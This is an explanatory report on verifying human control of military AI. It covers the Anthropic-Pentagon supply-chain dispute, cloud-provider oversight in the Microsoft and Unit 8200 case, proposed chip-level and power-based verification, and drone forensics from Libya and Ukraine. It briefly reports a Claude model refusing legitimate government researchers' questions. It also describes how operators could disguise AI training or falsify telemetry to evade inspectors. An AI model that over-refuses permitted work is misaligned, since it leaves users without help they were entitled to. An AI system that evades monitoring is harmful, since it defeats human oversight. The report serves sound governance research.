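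The appeals court in Washington interpreted the statute in its case differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the majority held that the statute requires only a reasonable concern about the product, not bad intent by the supplier. The dissenting judge thought it did require malice. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy.

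The evidence for the majority's concern seems fairly thin. One piece was that Claude had refused questions from researchers at a government agency. The California order identifies a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and records that Anthropic promptly worked with the agency to fix the problem. The other piece, according to Steptoe, was that Anthropic had called a potential military operation a violation of its terms. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company never objected to particular operations. But the majority only had to decide whether Hegseth's worry that Claude would fail in battle was reasonable, not whether such a failure was likely.

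The second designation is still in force as of late November. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Anthropic's products from their Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

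The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is a much broader restriction than the two limits in the court record. He may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms, or what he thinks the two limits would imply in practice. The same article, citing CNBC, reports that American forces kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

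### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and published parts of it the next day. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and claimed to have kept the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on other high-stakes automated decisions. The full contract isn't public, so the comparison relies on the published excerpts and OpenAI's explanation of them.

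| | Pentagon's standard term | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Any lawful use | Prohibited | Prohibited where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Any lawful use | Mass surveillance prohibited | Must follow existing law; an amendment in early March excludes intentional domestic surveillance |
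| The supplier's view of use | None required | No direct view | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and keeps its own safety filters |

OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than it looks. It mostly prohibits what the Pentagon's own rules already prohibit, and the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a human decision on each target. The clause may still have some value, because breaking those rules would also breach the contract.

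OpenAI also says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. If so, revising the directive later would not loosen the contract, which would solve the problem of a state rewriting its own standard. Outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's claim from the excerpts.

The more important difference is probably in the last row. A company that runs the model has some chance of noticing forbidden use, and a munition that flies without a radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre. OpenAI's arrangement may therefore produce more evidence, although Anthropic's wording was stricter.

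### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a government, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither has any say over a company's terms of service. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander would have to know dozens of companies' rules, and a dispute over their meaning could arise during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

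Anthropic's best argument is that it trained Claude and knew the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which it told the Pentagon. A manufacturer that refuses to certify a 500-kilogram rope for 1,000 kilograms isn't setting mountaineering policy, and by the same reasoning Anthropic wasn't setting military policy. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have barely restricted it in practice, although it may have objected more to the precedent than to the limits.

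The argument from knowledge is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question, and the two sides could have agreed to lift the limit once Claude passed a test. On surveillance, Anthropic argued mainly that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but it is a reason to change the law. A company that enforces the change through its contracts comes closer to setting policy.

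The two positions are partly compatible. Lin's rulings left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and even Thayer thinks a company may refuse to sell. The courts disagreed about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for rejecting Pentagon demands. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* likewise says the government could use the statute against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

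The Washington ruling complicates verification. According to Mondaq, the majority reasoned that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't access the model after delivery. A restraint built into a product is usually better evidence of control than a written promise, because testers can try to bypass it. But commanders see the same restraint as a possible failure, and a supplier that adds one without being asked now risks exclusion. The buyer can avoid this conflict by requiring the restraint in its own specification, as in the recall clause above.

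### Buyers and builders abroad

Purchasing rules affect only what the buyer pays for. A British requirement based on JSP 936 applies to British and foreign companies that bid for the contract, but not to what they sell elsewhere. A small country that buys a finished drone from abroad may have to accept the maker's design, because its order is too small to justify changing it.

Rivals cannot rely on procurement rules to bind states that build their own weapons. The state owns the largest arms makers in Russia and China, so a contract clause on human control would be a promise from one part of the government to another. The clause could still be useful to that government, but a rival could not enforce it and would probably never see it.

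Exporters have more influence, because most governments require a licence for arms sales and can attach conditions. These conditions usually restrict who may receive the weapon and how it may be used. The United States also inspects some of the weapons it has exported, mostly by checking serial numbers and storage. Inspectors can establish where a missile is from these checks, but they can't determine who decided to fire it.

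Two recent cases suggest when a buyer will keep to such conditions. Germany had bought Swiss ammunition for its Gepard anti-aircraft guns on the condition that it would not pass the ammunition on without Switzerland's permission. When Germany wanted to give it to Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland refused, and Germany complied despite the urgency. Germany then arranged for a German company to make the ammunition instead.

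Canada had sold Turkey cameras for armed drones. In 2021 it cancelled the export permits after concluding that the cameras had reached the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, contrary to Turkey's assurances. By then a Turkish company had developed a replacement. Canada eased its restrictions in 2024 after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO, a step unrelated to how the drones were used.

Germany kept its promise because it valued the relationship and could find another source. Turkey did not keep its assurances, and it was penalized when it was already becoming less dependent on the seller. Both conditions also concerned where equipment went, which is much easier to establish than whether an officer judged an attack.

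A condition on human control would therefore need to be built into the product. An exporter could sell only munitions that turn away when they lose their link, and test samples before shipping them. A buyer could accept this, as it could accept a limit on range, without agreeing on what control means. But the buyer might replace the software after delivery, so the exporter would need the right to inspect the munitions later, or at least the power to withhold updates.

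That power may be greater for AI than it was for cameras or ammunition, since a weapon that recognises radars soon becomes less useful unless someone updates it to recognise new ones. But the exporter must be willing to lose the sale, because a buyer that dislikes the condition can look for a less demanding seller, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms.

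## Cloud services, chips and general-purpose AI models

Dual-use AI means models, chips and cloud services that serve both civilian and military purposes. A force that relies on it leaves some evidence with civilian companies, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Microsoft was in a slightly better position in 2025, when journalists accused an Israeli intelligence unit of misusing Microsoft's cloud, because Microsoft owned the computers and billed the unit for using them.

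### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft (2025) reported in May that its first inquiry, based on interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents, had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had used Microsoft's AI or its cloud platform, Azure, to target or harm people in Gaza. The inquiry had also found no breach of Microsoft's terms, which require customers to practise "human oversight" of AI. But Microsoft can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or on the government cloud that other companies provide to the ministry.

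On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a military unit was using Azure to store phone call recordings obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to EFF, an American digital-rights group, the investigation also alleged that the unit used Azure and AI to power its targeting systems. Microsoft's statements don't name the unit, but the Guardian identified it as Unit 8200, an elite spy agency within the military (The National, 2025). Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so on 15 August it announced a second inquiry by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from a technical consultancy.

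The company's president, Brad Smith, gave employees the interim result on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open anything the ministry stored, because Microsoft promises customers not to read their content in this type of investigation. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

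Covington's later work did not change these findings, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but the summary doesn't record an answer.

Microsoft knew that the ministry had used its storage and AI services, which it sells to many customers, and it had a newspaper's account of what they were used for. It never claimed to have confirmed what was in the files. This evidence was enough for a supplier, which can stop selling a service on suspicion, but it would be a weak basis for accusing a state of breaking a treaty.

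### What a bill can show

Billing and usage data typically show which account used which service, in which region, when and how much. Say an account's storage grows by 100 terabytes in a month. Telephone audio takes up about half a megabyte a minute, so this could be 200 million minutes of calls. It could also be 50,000 hours of video, which seventy drones filming around the clock would produce in the same month. If the bill includes 150 million minutes of speech transcription, phone calls become much the likelier explanation. (The figures are invented.)

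Even the second bill wouldn't show whose calls were transcribed, or whether anyone used a transcript to choose a target. Human oversight is even harder to check this way. If a force runs 30,000 images through a recognition model in an hour, nobody can have studied each image, but officers may have studied the three that led to a decision. The first inquiry's failure to find a breach is therefore weak evidence that the ministry's officers were overseeing anything.

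A contract could let the supplier read customers' files when it suspects misuse, but few defence ministries would sign one. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources were outside the company and had information that its privacy commitments prevented it from accessing. Much of the useful evidence seems to have come from human sources.

Microsoft's employees were not necessarily a reliable source on how the ministry used its systems. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about this use. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026. Microsoft doesn't mention this in its summary, but it promises to look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain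 countries, and describes a new channel for anonymous reports. Clearances matter because an employee who holds one may know about a customer's work and be forbidden to tell headquarters.

Cutting off the services also had a limited effect. GeekWire, an American technology news site, reports that sources told the Guardian Unit 8200 had moved the data in early August, more than a month before Microsoft acted, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*, also citing Globes, reports that some Israeli defence work had moved to Amazon and Google by May 2026. Once a customer leaves, the supplier can no longer enforce its terms or see what the customer does.

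### Proposals for checks between states

A rival state can't have its own lawyers review Microsoft's records, so researchers have proposed ways for states to check each other's AI computing directly, mostly to support agreements on the largest and most dangerous models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear material. Inspectors would have to establish that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that the state has no large-scale undeclared computing.

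Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence. The first relies on security features built into AI chips. Two more use devices attached from outside: taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The table adds chip inventories, which support several of these layers, and groups the last three together.

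| Method | What it could show | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many AI chips a state has, and where | Ordinary accounting, but chips sold before it began are hard to trace | Makers' and buyers' records, and visits to data centres |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training a model, running one or doing other work | Promising tests on single chips | A probe on the power supply, protected from tampering |
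| Network taps | Whether the traffic between chips fits the declared program | Needs more development | Devices inside the data centre that both sides have vetted |
| Attestation | Which program ran on a chip | In commercial use, but doubtful against a great power | Chips with the feature, and trust in their maker |
| People | What staff or spies learned | Available now, with uncertain reliability | Protected contact with employees, or none for spies |

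Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly assumes substantial political will for cooperation. That is a large assumption to make about autonomous weapons, since the Geneva talks have not yet obliged states to allow outside checks.

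### Counting chips and computation

A chip inventory applies the stocktaking used for plutonium to the chips a state has made or bought, allowing for exports and scrapped chips. But a chip in the right building can still do forbidden work, so they also have to account for its time:

*chips × days − idle time − declared work = unexplained chip-days*

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. Power meter readings suggest that the chips were idle for 100,000 chip-days, and the declared work explains another 790,000. That leaves 10,000 chip-days unexplained, or about 1 per cent of the total, which is within the margin of error if the estimates are accurate to within 2 per cent.

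An unreported training run on 5,000 chips for 60 days would use 300,000 chip-days, so inspectors would almost certainly notice it. Training a small model to recognise one kind of radar might use eight chips for five days, or 40 chip-days, which is far too little for them to notice. (The figures are invented.) Baker and colleagues accept this limit and cover only computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for months.

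### Telling training from use

Inspectors may want to know whether chips are training a model (creating or changing it) or only running a finished one. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to tell the difference by measuring the electricity supply. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a chip common in AI data centres, and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Training stood out because the program's regular updates to the model's parameters each caused a brief dip in power.

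The classifier sorted the recordings into training, running a model, and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. It was less reliable when the operator disguised training, although better versions recovered most of the loss. All these results come from one chip. If the same 3 per cent error rate held in a data centre of 10,000 chips, each round of measurements would misclassify about 300 of them, so inspectors would need repeated readings before they accused anyone.

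An outside probe has the advantage that the operator doesn't control it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, classified workloads from readings the chips already provide. This would be cheaper, but the operator's software reports those readings and could falsify them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements of an H200's supply current, in this case to check declared work.

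A positive result can mislead too. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes five loads that weren't training but had a similar power pattern. All three decision rules classified each load as training in at least 97 per cent of traces. A detection therefore shows that a load had the power pattern of training, and inspectors would need other evidence to establish that anyone trained a model.

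The bigger limitation for verifying human control is that the categories are too broad. A model that finds tumours on medical scans and a model that finds tanks on satellite images both count as AI. An inspector who knows only that a chip is running one of them can't tell which one, let alone what people do with its output.

### Secure hardware and attestation

Attestation provides more specific evidence, a signed proof that a particular program ran on particular hardware. The maker puts a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign messages without revealing it. When a program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short code calculated from the program's contents. An inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together, which prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The inspector checks the signature with a public key from the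 maker and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

Some chips combine this with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or sealed off from the computer's owner even while a program is using it. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it, according to Harack (2026) in Lawfare. He describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data to each other. The same feature would make it harder for a cloud company to read a customer's files, so it helps an inspector only if the customer agrees to the inspection.

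Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but doubts that it would withstand attacks by the United States or China. The chip maker's key is another weakness, because neither country has much reason to trust a signature from a chip made by the other. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the complete structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

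Harack and colleagues propose a second method that doesn't depend on new features in the AI chips. Simpler devices in the network would hash all the data that enters and leaves them. Later, the state would bring selected data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. An agreed program there would check the data against the hashes and the rules, and release only the verdict. Inspectors would choose the sample after receiving the hashes, so the state couldn't follow the rules only in the computations it expected them to examine. Harack and colleagues think off-chip devices might take only several months of focused work to deploy, while new chip features would take years. They say it is still unclear how difficult and expensive the network method would be at scale.

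### A targeting model on an inspected server

Suppose the two rivals introduced earlier let each other use AI to propose targets on three conditions: both have tested the version of the model in use, the screen shows the date of every image, and the program forwards a proposal only after someone with an authorised key approves it. One rival runs the model on eight chips in a sealed container, which inspectors examine before the army moves it to a secret location. Harack and colleagues list such containers as a subject for research, because armed forces won't want to reveal where their computers are.

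1. Both sides test version 7 of the model and the approval program, and record the hashes.
2. When the server starts, it signs the hash of the software it has loaded. The hash matches version 7.
3. At 03:10:00 the model receives satellite images and proposes a radar site. The server signs a record that ties together the version, the images and the proposal.
4. At 03:10:20 the program receives an approval with Captain A's key and forwards the proposal. The server signs this as well.
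5. Six months later, inspectors pick this record at random. They run the same images through version 7 in the neutral data centre and get the same proposal.

If the hardware is sound, the inspectors know which version ran, what it received and what it proposed. They also know the program displayed the date of the images and could not forward any proposal without an approval. This is better evidence than most forces could offer today. Attestation could also help inspectors check compliance with a rule that software must flag outdated intelligence, which staff reportedly expected Maven to do.

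The inspectors still don't know whether Captain A weighed the decision. The captain may have spent those 20 seconds comparing the images with a live drone video, or may have pressed the button while talking to a colleague. Somebody may have connected the key to a script that approves everything after 20 seconds. The server would sign the same record in all three cases, because it registers only that it received a valid approval.

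More attestation wouldn't solve this, because the server could prove that the captain opened every image but not that the captain looked at it. Better evidence would have to come from the captain's behaviour, for example from how the captain responds to false targets planted in an exercise. Attestation could improve that test by showing that the force used the same software in the exercise as in the war.

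The proof also covers only what happened on the server. Harack and colleagues note that the same output can comply with a rule in one context and break it in another. For example, a security tester or a criminal could use a model that finds weaknesses in software. Similarly, version 7 could give the same answer about the same images whether or not a family had moved in beside the radar an hour earlier. Inspecting this container also wouldn't reveal a second, undeclared server with no approval step.

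Data-centre checks would be better suited to verifying promises other than human control. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could restrict very large models specialised for military use, for instance by limiting the use of weapons data in training. Harack expects that a state could show that its civilian computers are doing civilian work. Either promise might reassure a rival that fears a sudden military use of a country's biggest data centres. But a state could keep both promises and still let a small model choose targets without human approval.

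### Models that need no data centre

Baker and colleagues leave out small-scale computing because checking it could intrude on consumer hardware and would need more precise methods. They acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and the radar munition's use is very narrow.

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and estimate that it would still be only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They attribute this partly to technical obstacles but more to politics, since few armed forces would let a rival examine the electronics of a weapon they might use against it. In principle, a secure chip in a drone could sign its software before launch and show that the recall function was installed, much as Mittelsteadt proposed. But the owner would have to let inspectors examine the drone to make sure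 that no second processor could bypass the chip.

The maker may not be able to see or stop military use either. SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* notes that civilian drones increasingly have AI features that identify and track people and objects. The largest maker, DJI, opposes any use of its products as weapons, yet armed forces have used its drones on a massive scale in Ukraine. Unlike Microsoft, a company that has sold a drone through a shop may have no continuing contract, no bill and no services it can switch off.

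Open-weight models raise the same difficulty for software. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model, alter it and run it on their own hardware. A language model with 14 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 7 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The user needs no account with the developer, so there is no usage log to inspect and no subscription to disable. SIPRI warns that releasing highly capable open-weight models could affect how countries compete over military AI.

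Inspectors in a data centre might have observed the model's original training, but a company may have trained it openly for civilian customers. If an army later adapts the model to interpret drone video, the hash of its parameters changes, so inspectors can no longer identify it from a list of known models. The adaptation may need only a few chips for a few days, well below what chip accounting would detect. Inspectors would probably need the weapon itself, or its wreckage, to find out what such a model does in it.

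## Evidence from drones used in Libya and Ukraine

Investigators can sometimes examine a weapon without its owner's consent, because drone attacks leave wreckage on the other side's territory. They can also record radio signals, study videos and question prisoners. Such evidence from Libya and Ukraine has led to claims that drones chose their own targets.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In spring 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, pushed the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. The panel that monitors sanctions on Libya for the UN Security Council wrote in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small rotary-wing loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. According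 to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The panel's wording supports less than the newspaper reports that drones might have attacked people on their own for the first time. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone hit any given convoy, and a weapon that doesn't require a data link may still have one. The panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report doesn't say for certain that such systems killed anyone. An article in the ICRC's online casebook quotes the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's report, those words follow a reference to Pantsir air-defence systems,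 so they probably describe lost equipment.

For its whole account of how the fighting changed, the panel lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. The pandemic restricted the panel's travel, and its report mentions one visit to Libya, a month after the ceasefire. Readers can't judge whether the confidential sources knew how crews used the drones. Theatrum Belli's French critique *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* expresses doubt that anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio communications.

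The UN Panel of Experts on Libya was investigating who had broken the arms embargo, so it didn't need to establish whether people controlled the drones during attacks. It listed the Kargu-2 as a Turkish transfer identified on 27 May 2020, and that finding would be the same even if an operator had steered every drone by hand.

STM's chief executive denied that the drone attacks autonomously and stressed "a manual operator pressing a button", The EurAsian Times reported. This would contradict the panel's account if the operator pressed the button after seeing a particular target, but not if the operator pressed it at launch. The denial is harder to assess because STM itself said that the Kargu uses machine learning "to select and engage targets", according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. *Western Media Targets STM's Kargu-2*, in the Turkish trade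 publication TurDef, describes the autonomy more narrowly, saying that the autonomous mode covers navigation and that the drone doesn't decide on the target. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the allegation but acknowledged that the capability was technologically possible, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*.

UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* argued that it was time to settle the difficult questions of definition. A definition would not have resolved the Libyan case, because nobody outside the forces involved knew what a particular drone did on a particular day.

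### Capability, enabled mode and actual use

Much of the confusion about the Kargu-2 comes from treating three claims as one:

- **Capability:** the drone's hardware and software can find and attack a target without an operator.
- **Enabled mode:** somebody switched that function on for a particular flight.
- **Actual use:** the drone chose the target in the attack under investigation.

An enabled mode can go unused, for example if the operator spots a truck and takes over before the software finds anything. In the Libyan case, STM's description supports the claim that the drone had the capability, and the panel's word "programmed" suggests that the mode was enabled. The public evidence doesn't establish that the mode was used in any single attack.

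In many drones, an operator watching the video marks a target, such as a truck, and software guides the drone to it in the last seconds. The software stores that patch of the image, looks for the best match in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone still hits the truck, but a person selected it. Shevchuk's *Russia is deploying new 'Geran-Siker' drones* describes a Russian attack drone that works this way. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said that such drones could not independently distinguish targets.

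A drone that selects its own target must do so before it starts tracking. Its software searches each frame for objects, labels them (as "truck" or "person", for example) with a confidence score, and applies a rule, such as attacking the nearest truck that scores above 0.7. It can then use the same tracking program as a drone whose operator selects the target. The last five seconds of the two drones' attacks may therefore look identical from the ground, and both drones may carry the same camera and computer.

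### Inside the V2U

The best-documented candidate for machine selection is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published its components in June 2025 and claimed that it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Examiners found:

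- an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small American computer module that can run image-recognition models, on a Chinese circuit board;
- a solid-state drive, and a navigation system that compares the camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain;
- a downward-facing laser sensor, which may help the drone match the shape of the ground below;
- a way for an operator to fly it by video, using a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile phone company.

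United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* mentions the V2U's navigation system and SIM card, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) mentions its laser sensor.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, adds that the V2U drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, an openly available program for detecting objects in images. CSIS says the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is odd because YOLOv5 normally labels each object it finds. CSIS doesn't list the V2U's labels, which would show what its developers wanted it to look for.

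The drone may also choose the wrong target. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers is very achievable for such software. But both armies use civilian vehicles near the front, and the software would struggle to identify those as military without seeing uniformed soldiers get in.

The strongest evidence is CSIS's report that drones Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communication system. Those intercepted in June and July had mobile-network modems. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov had already reported at least three drones without modems and concluded that the V2U now attacks autonomously, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. Unless the examiners missed another receiver, nobody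 could have steered these drones or approved a target after launch.

But a person could have picked the target before launch. A technician might load photographs of one fuel depot and program the drone to dive when its camera detects a match. The drone wouldn't need a modem for that. To rule this out, examiners would need the mission file from the drive, or evidence that the drone hit something its crew couldn't have known about in advance.

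CSIS describes a May 2025 incident that may be evidence of this kind. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If the account is right, the drones probably made the choice themselves. However, versions without modems appeared only later, so an operator may have been able to intervene. CSIS also doesn't explain how observers knew the planned route. Its conclusion that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone seems reasonable for the later versions, but this incident alone is weak support for it.

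A second Russian drone, the cheap, mass-produced Molniya, raises the same problem. It normally homes in on a target that an operator has locked, according to CSIS. In July 2026, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* described one that struck a Ukrainian facility and carried only a camera and a computer, with no visible control antenna. If it had no control link, no operator could have locked the target in flight, but the crew could have chosen the facility beforehand because it doesn't move.

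Parts that are present can be just as ambiguous. Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a Shahed attack drone, together with a camera and a radio modem. Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI* reports that the agency said the module was for "additional guidance or automatic target selection", but only the software could show which.

### What each kind of evidence can support

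| Evidence | Capability | Enabled mode | Use in one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | Good for hardware | Weak | A missing receiver rules out remote control |
| Onboard memory | Best, if examiners can read the software | Good, from settings and mission files | Good, if the drone kept a log that survived |
| Radio emissions | Show that a link exists | Suggestive | Show when the link was active, but not what the operator decided |
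| Video | Weak | Weak, unless the screen displays the mode | Shows the target and flight path |
| Operator testimony | Useful, but needs checking | Good, if the witness set up the flight | Potentially the best, but hard to confirm |
| Manuals and sales material | Show what the maker claims | Manuals may give default settings | None |

Testimony and video can support different conclusions without contradicting each other. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, said in an interview that he can switch on an AI feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, image-analysis software that the Lancet's maker advertises for its civilian drones, which makes the testimony more credible as evidence that the capability exists. But when Ukrainian specialists watched footage of a Lancet attacking a naval drone, they thought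 the flight path looked more like a person's steering. The feature may exist but have been off in that attack. A flight path is also only modest evidence either way, since software can manoeuvre too.

Video is better at showing where an attack happened than whether a person chose the target. In 2026 the France 24 Observers examined 13 videos of strikes by the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone, and placed nine more than 80 kilometres from the front line. An analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* said that the Hornet can select its own target, but the strike locations can't confirm this. Armed forces also choose which videos to publish, and some alter them. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, Russian sources began posting large numbers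 of AI-altered videos of flag raisings in June 2026 to claim the capture of places that Russian forces had not seized.

Apparent radio silence is easy to mistake for a lack of human control. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so an operator can control them until impact without emitting any radio signal. A drone on the mobile network emits a signal that is hard to distinguish from those of ordinary phones.

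The V2U's SIM card offers a better source, because the phone company may have a record of how much data the drone sent. Video at 2 megabits per second comes to 300 megabytes over twenty minutes, while occasional position reports might need less than one. If the company recorded only half a megabyte, nobody flew the drone by video over that connection. If it recorded 300, somebody could have watched the attack, but the record wouldn't show who chose the target. (The figures are invented.)

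Onboard memory could provide more evidence of human control than any other source, but a successful attack usually destroys it. Examiners therefore mostly see drones that failed, which are a biased sample. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes one such drone, a Russian model with final-stage guidance. A Ukrainian battalion obtained it because jamming brought it down before it had locked on to a target.

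Counting wrecks could seriously understate how often a force uses autonomous drones if jamming brings down more of the drones that need an operator. As an invented example, suppose a force flies 100 drones of each kind into the same jamming, which brings down 40 that need an operator and 5 that don't. Examiners would collect 45 drones, and 89 per cent of them would need an operator, although the force used both kinds equally.

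### Disproving a denial

One recovered drone may be enough to disprove a state's claim that none of its drones can choose a target. Examiners would have to find a program that detects objects and code that steers the drone towards them, but they wouldn't need to know whether anyone had ever switched this software on. The Geneva text describes autonomous weapons by what they can do, so the same evidence could also show that the drone fits that description.

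Proving that a drone lacks such a program is much harder. Finding none in ten recovered drones doesn't show that the eleventh lacks it, particularly when a crew can install new software in the field.

To judge how much control a person exercised in one strike, outsiders have to establish what the crew knew at launch, which limits it set, whether the link worked and whether anyone was watching. They may be able to answer one or two of these questions from wreckage. Anews noted in November 2026 that public information doesn't always establish the degree of human involvement in individual attacks. A state accused over a strike can usually reply that an officer approved it, and outsiders will rarely have the evidence to refute that.

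### What a standing body could add

A permanent investigative body could start with the question the Libya panel did not need to answer, and collect the relevant evidence before it disappears. It would need custody of wreckage, copies of memory made before anyone altered the original, and a reference collection of earlier versions.

An independent laboratory could also check one side's findings. Nearly all the published evidence on the V2U comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Sources differ even on the name of the circuit board. Hubina quotes Ukrainian intelligence as calling it a Leetop A203, while Long War Journal and CSIS call it an A603. This may be a typing error, or there may be two versions, and a laboratory with a few samples could probably find out which within a day. The laboratory should also accept Ukrainian drones that Russia submits.

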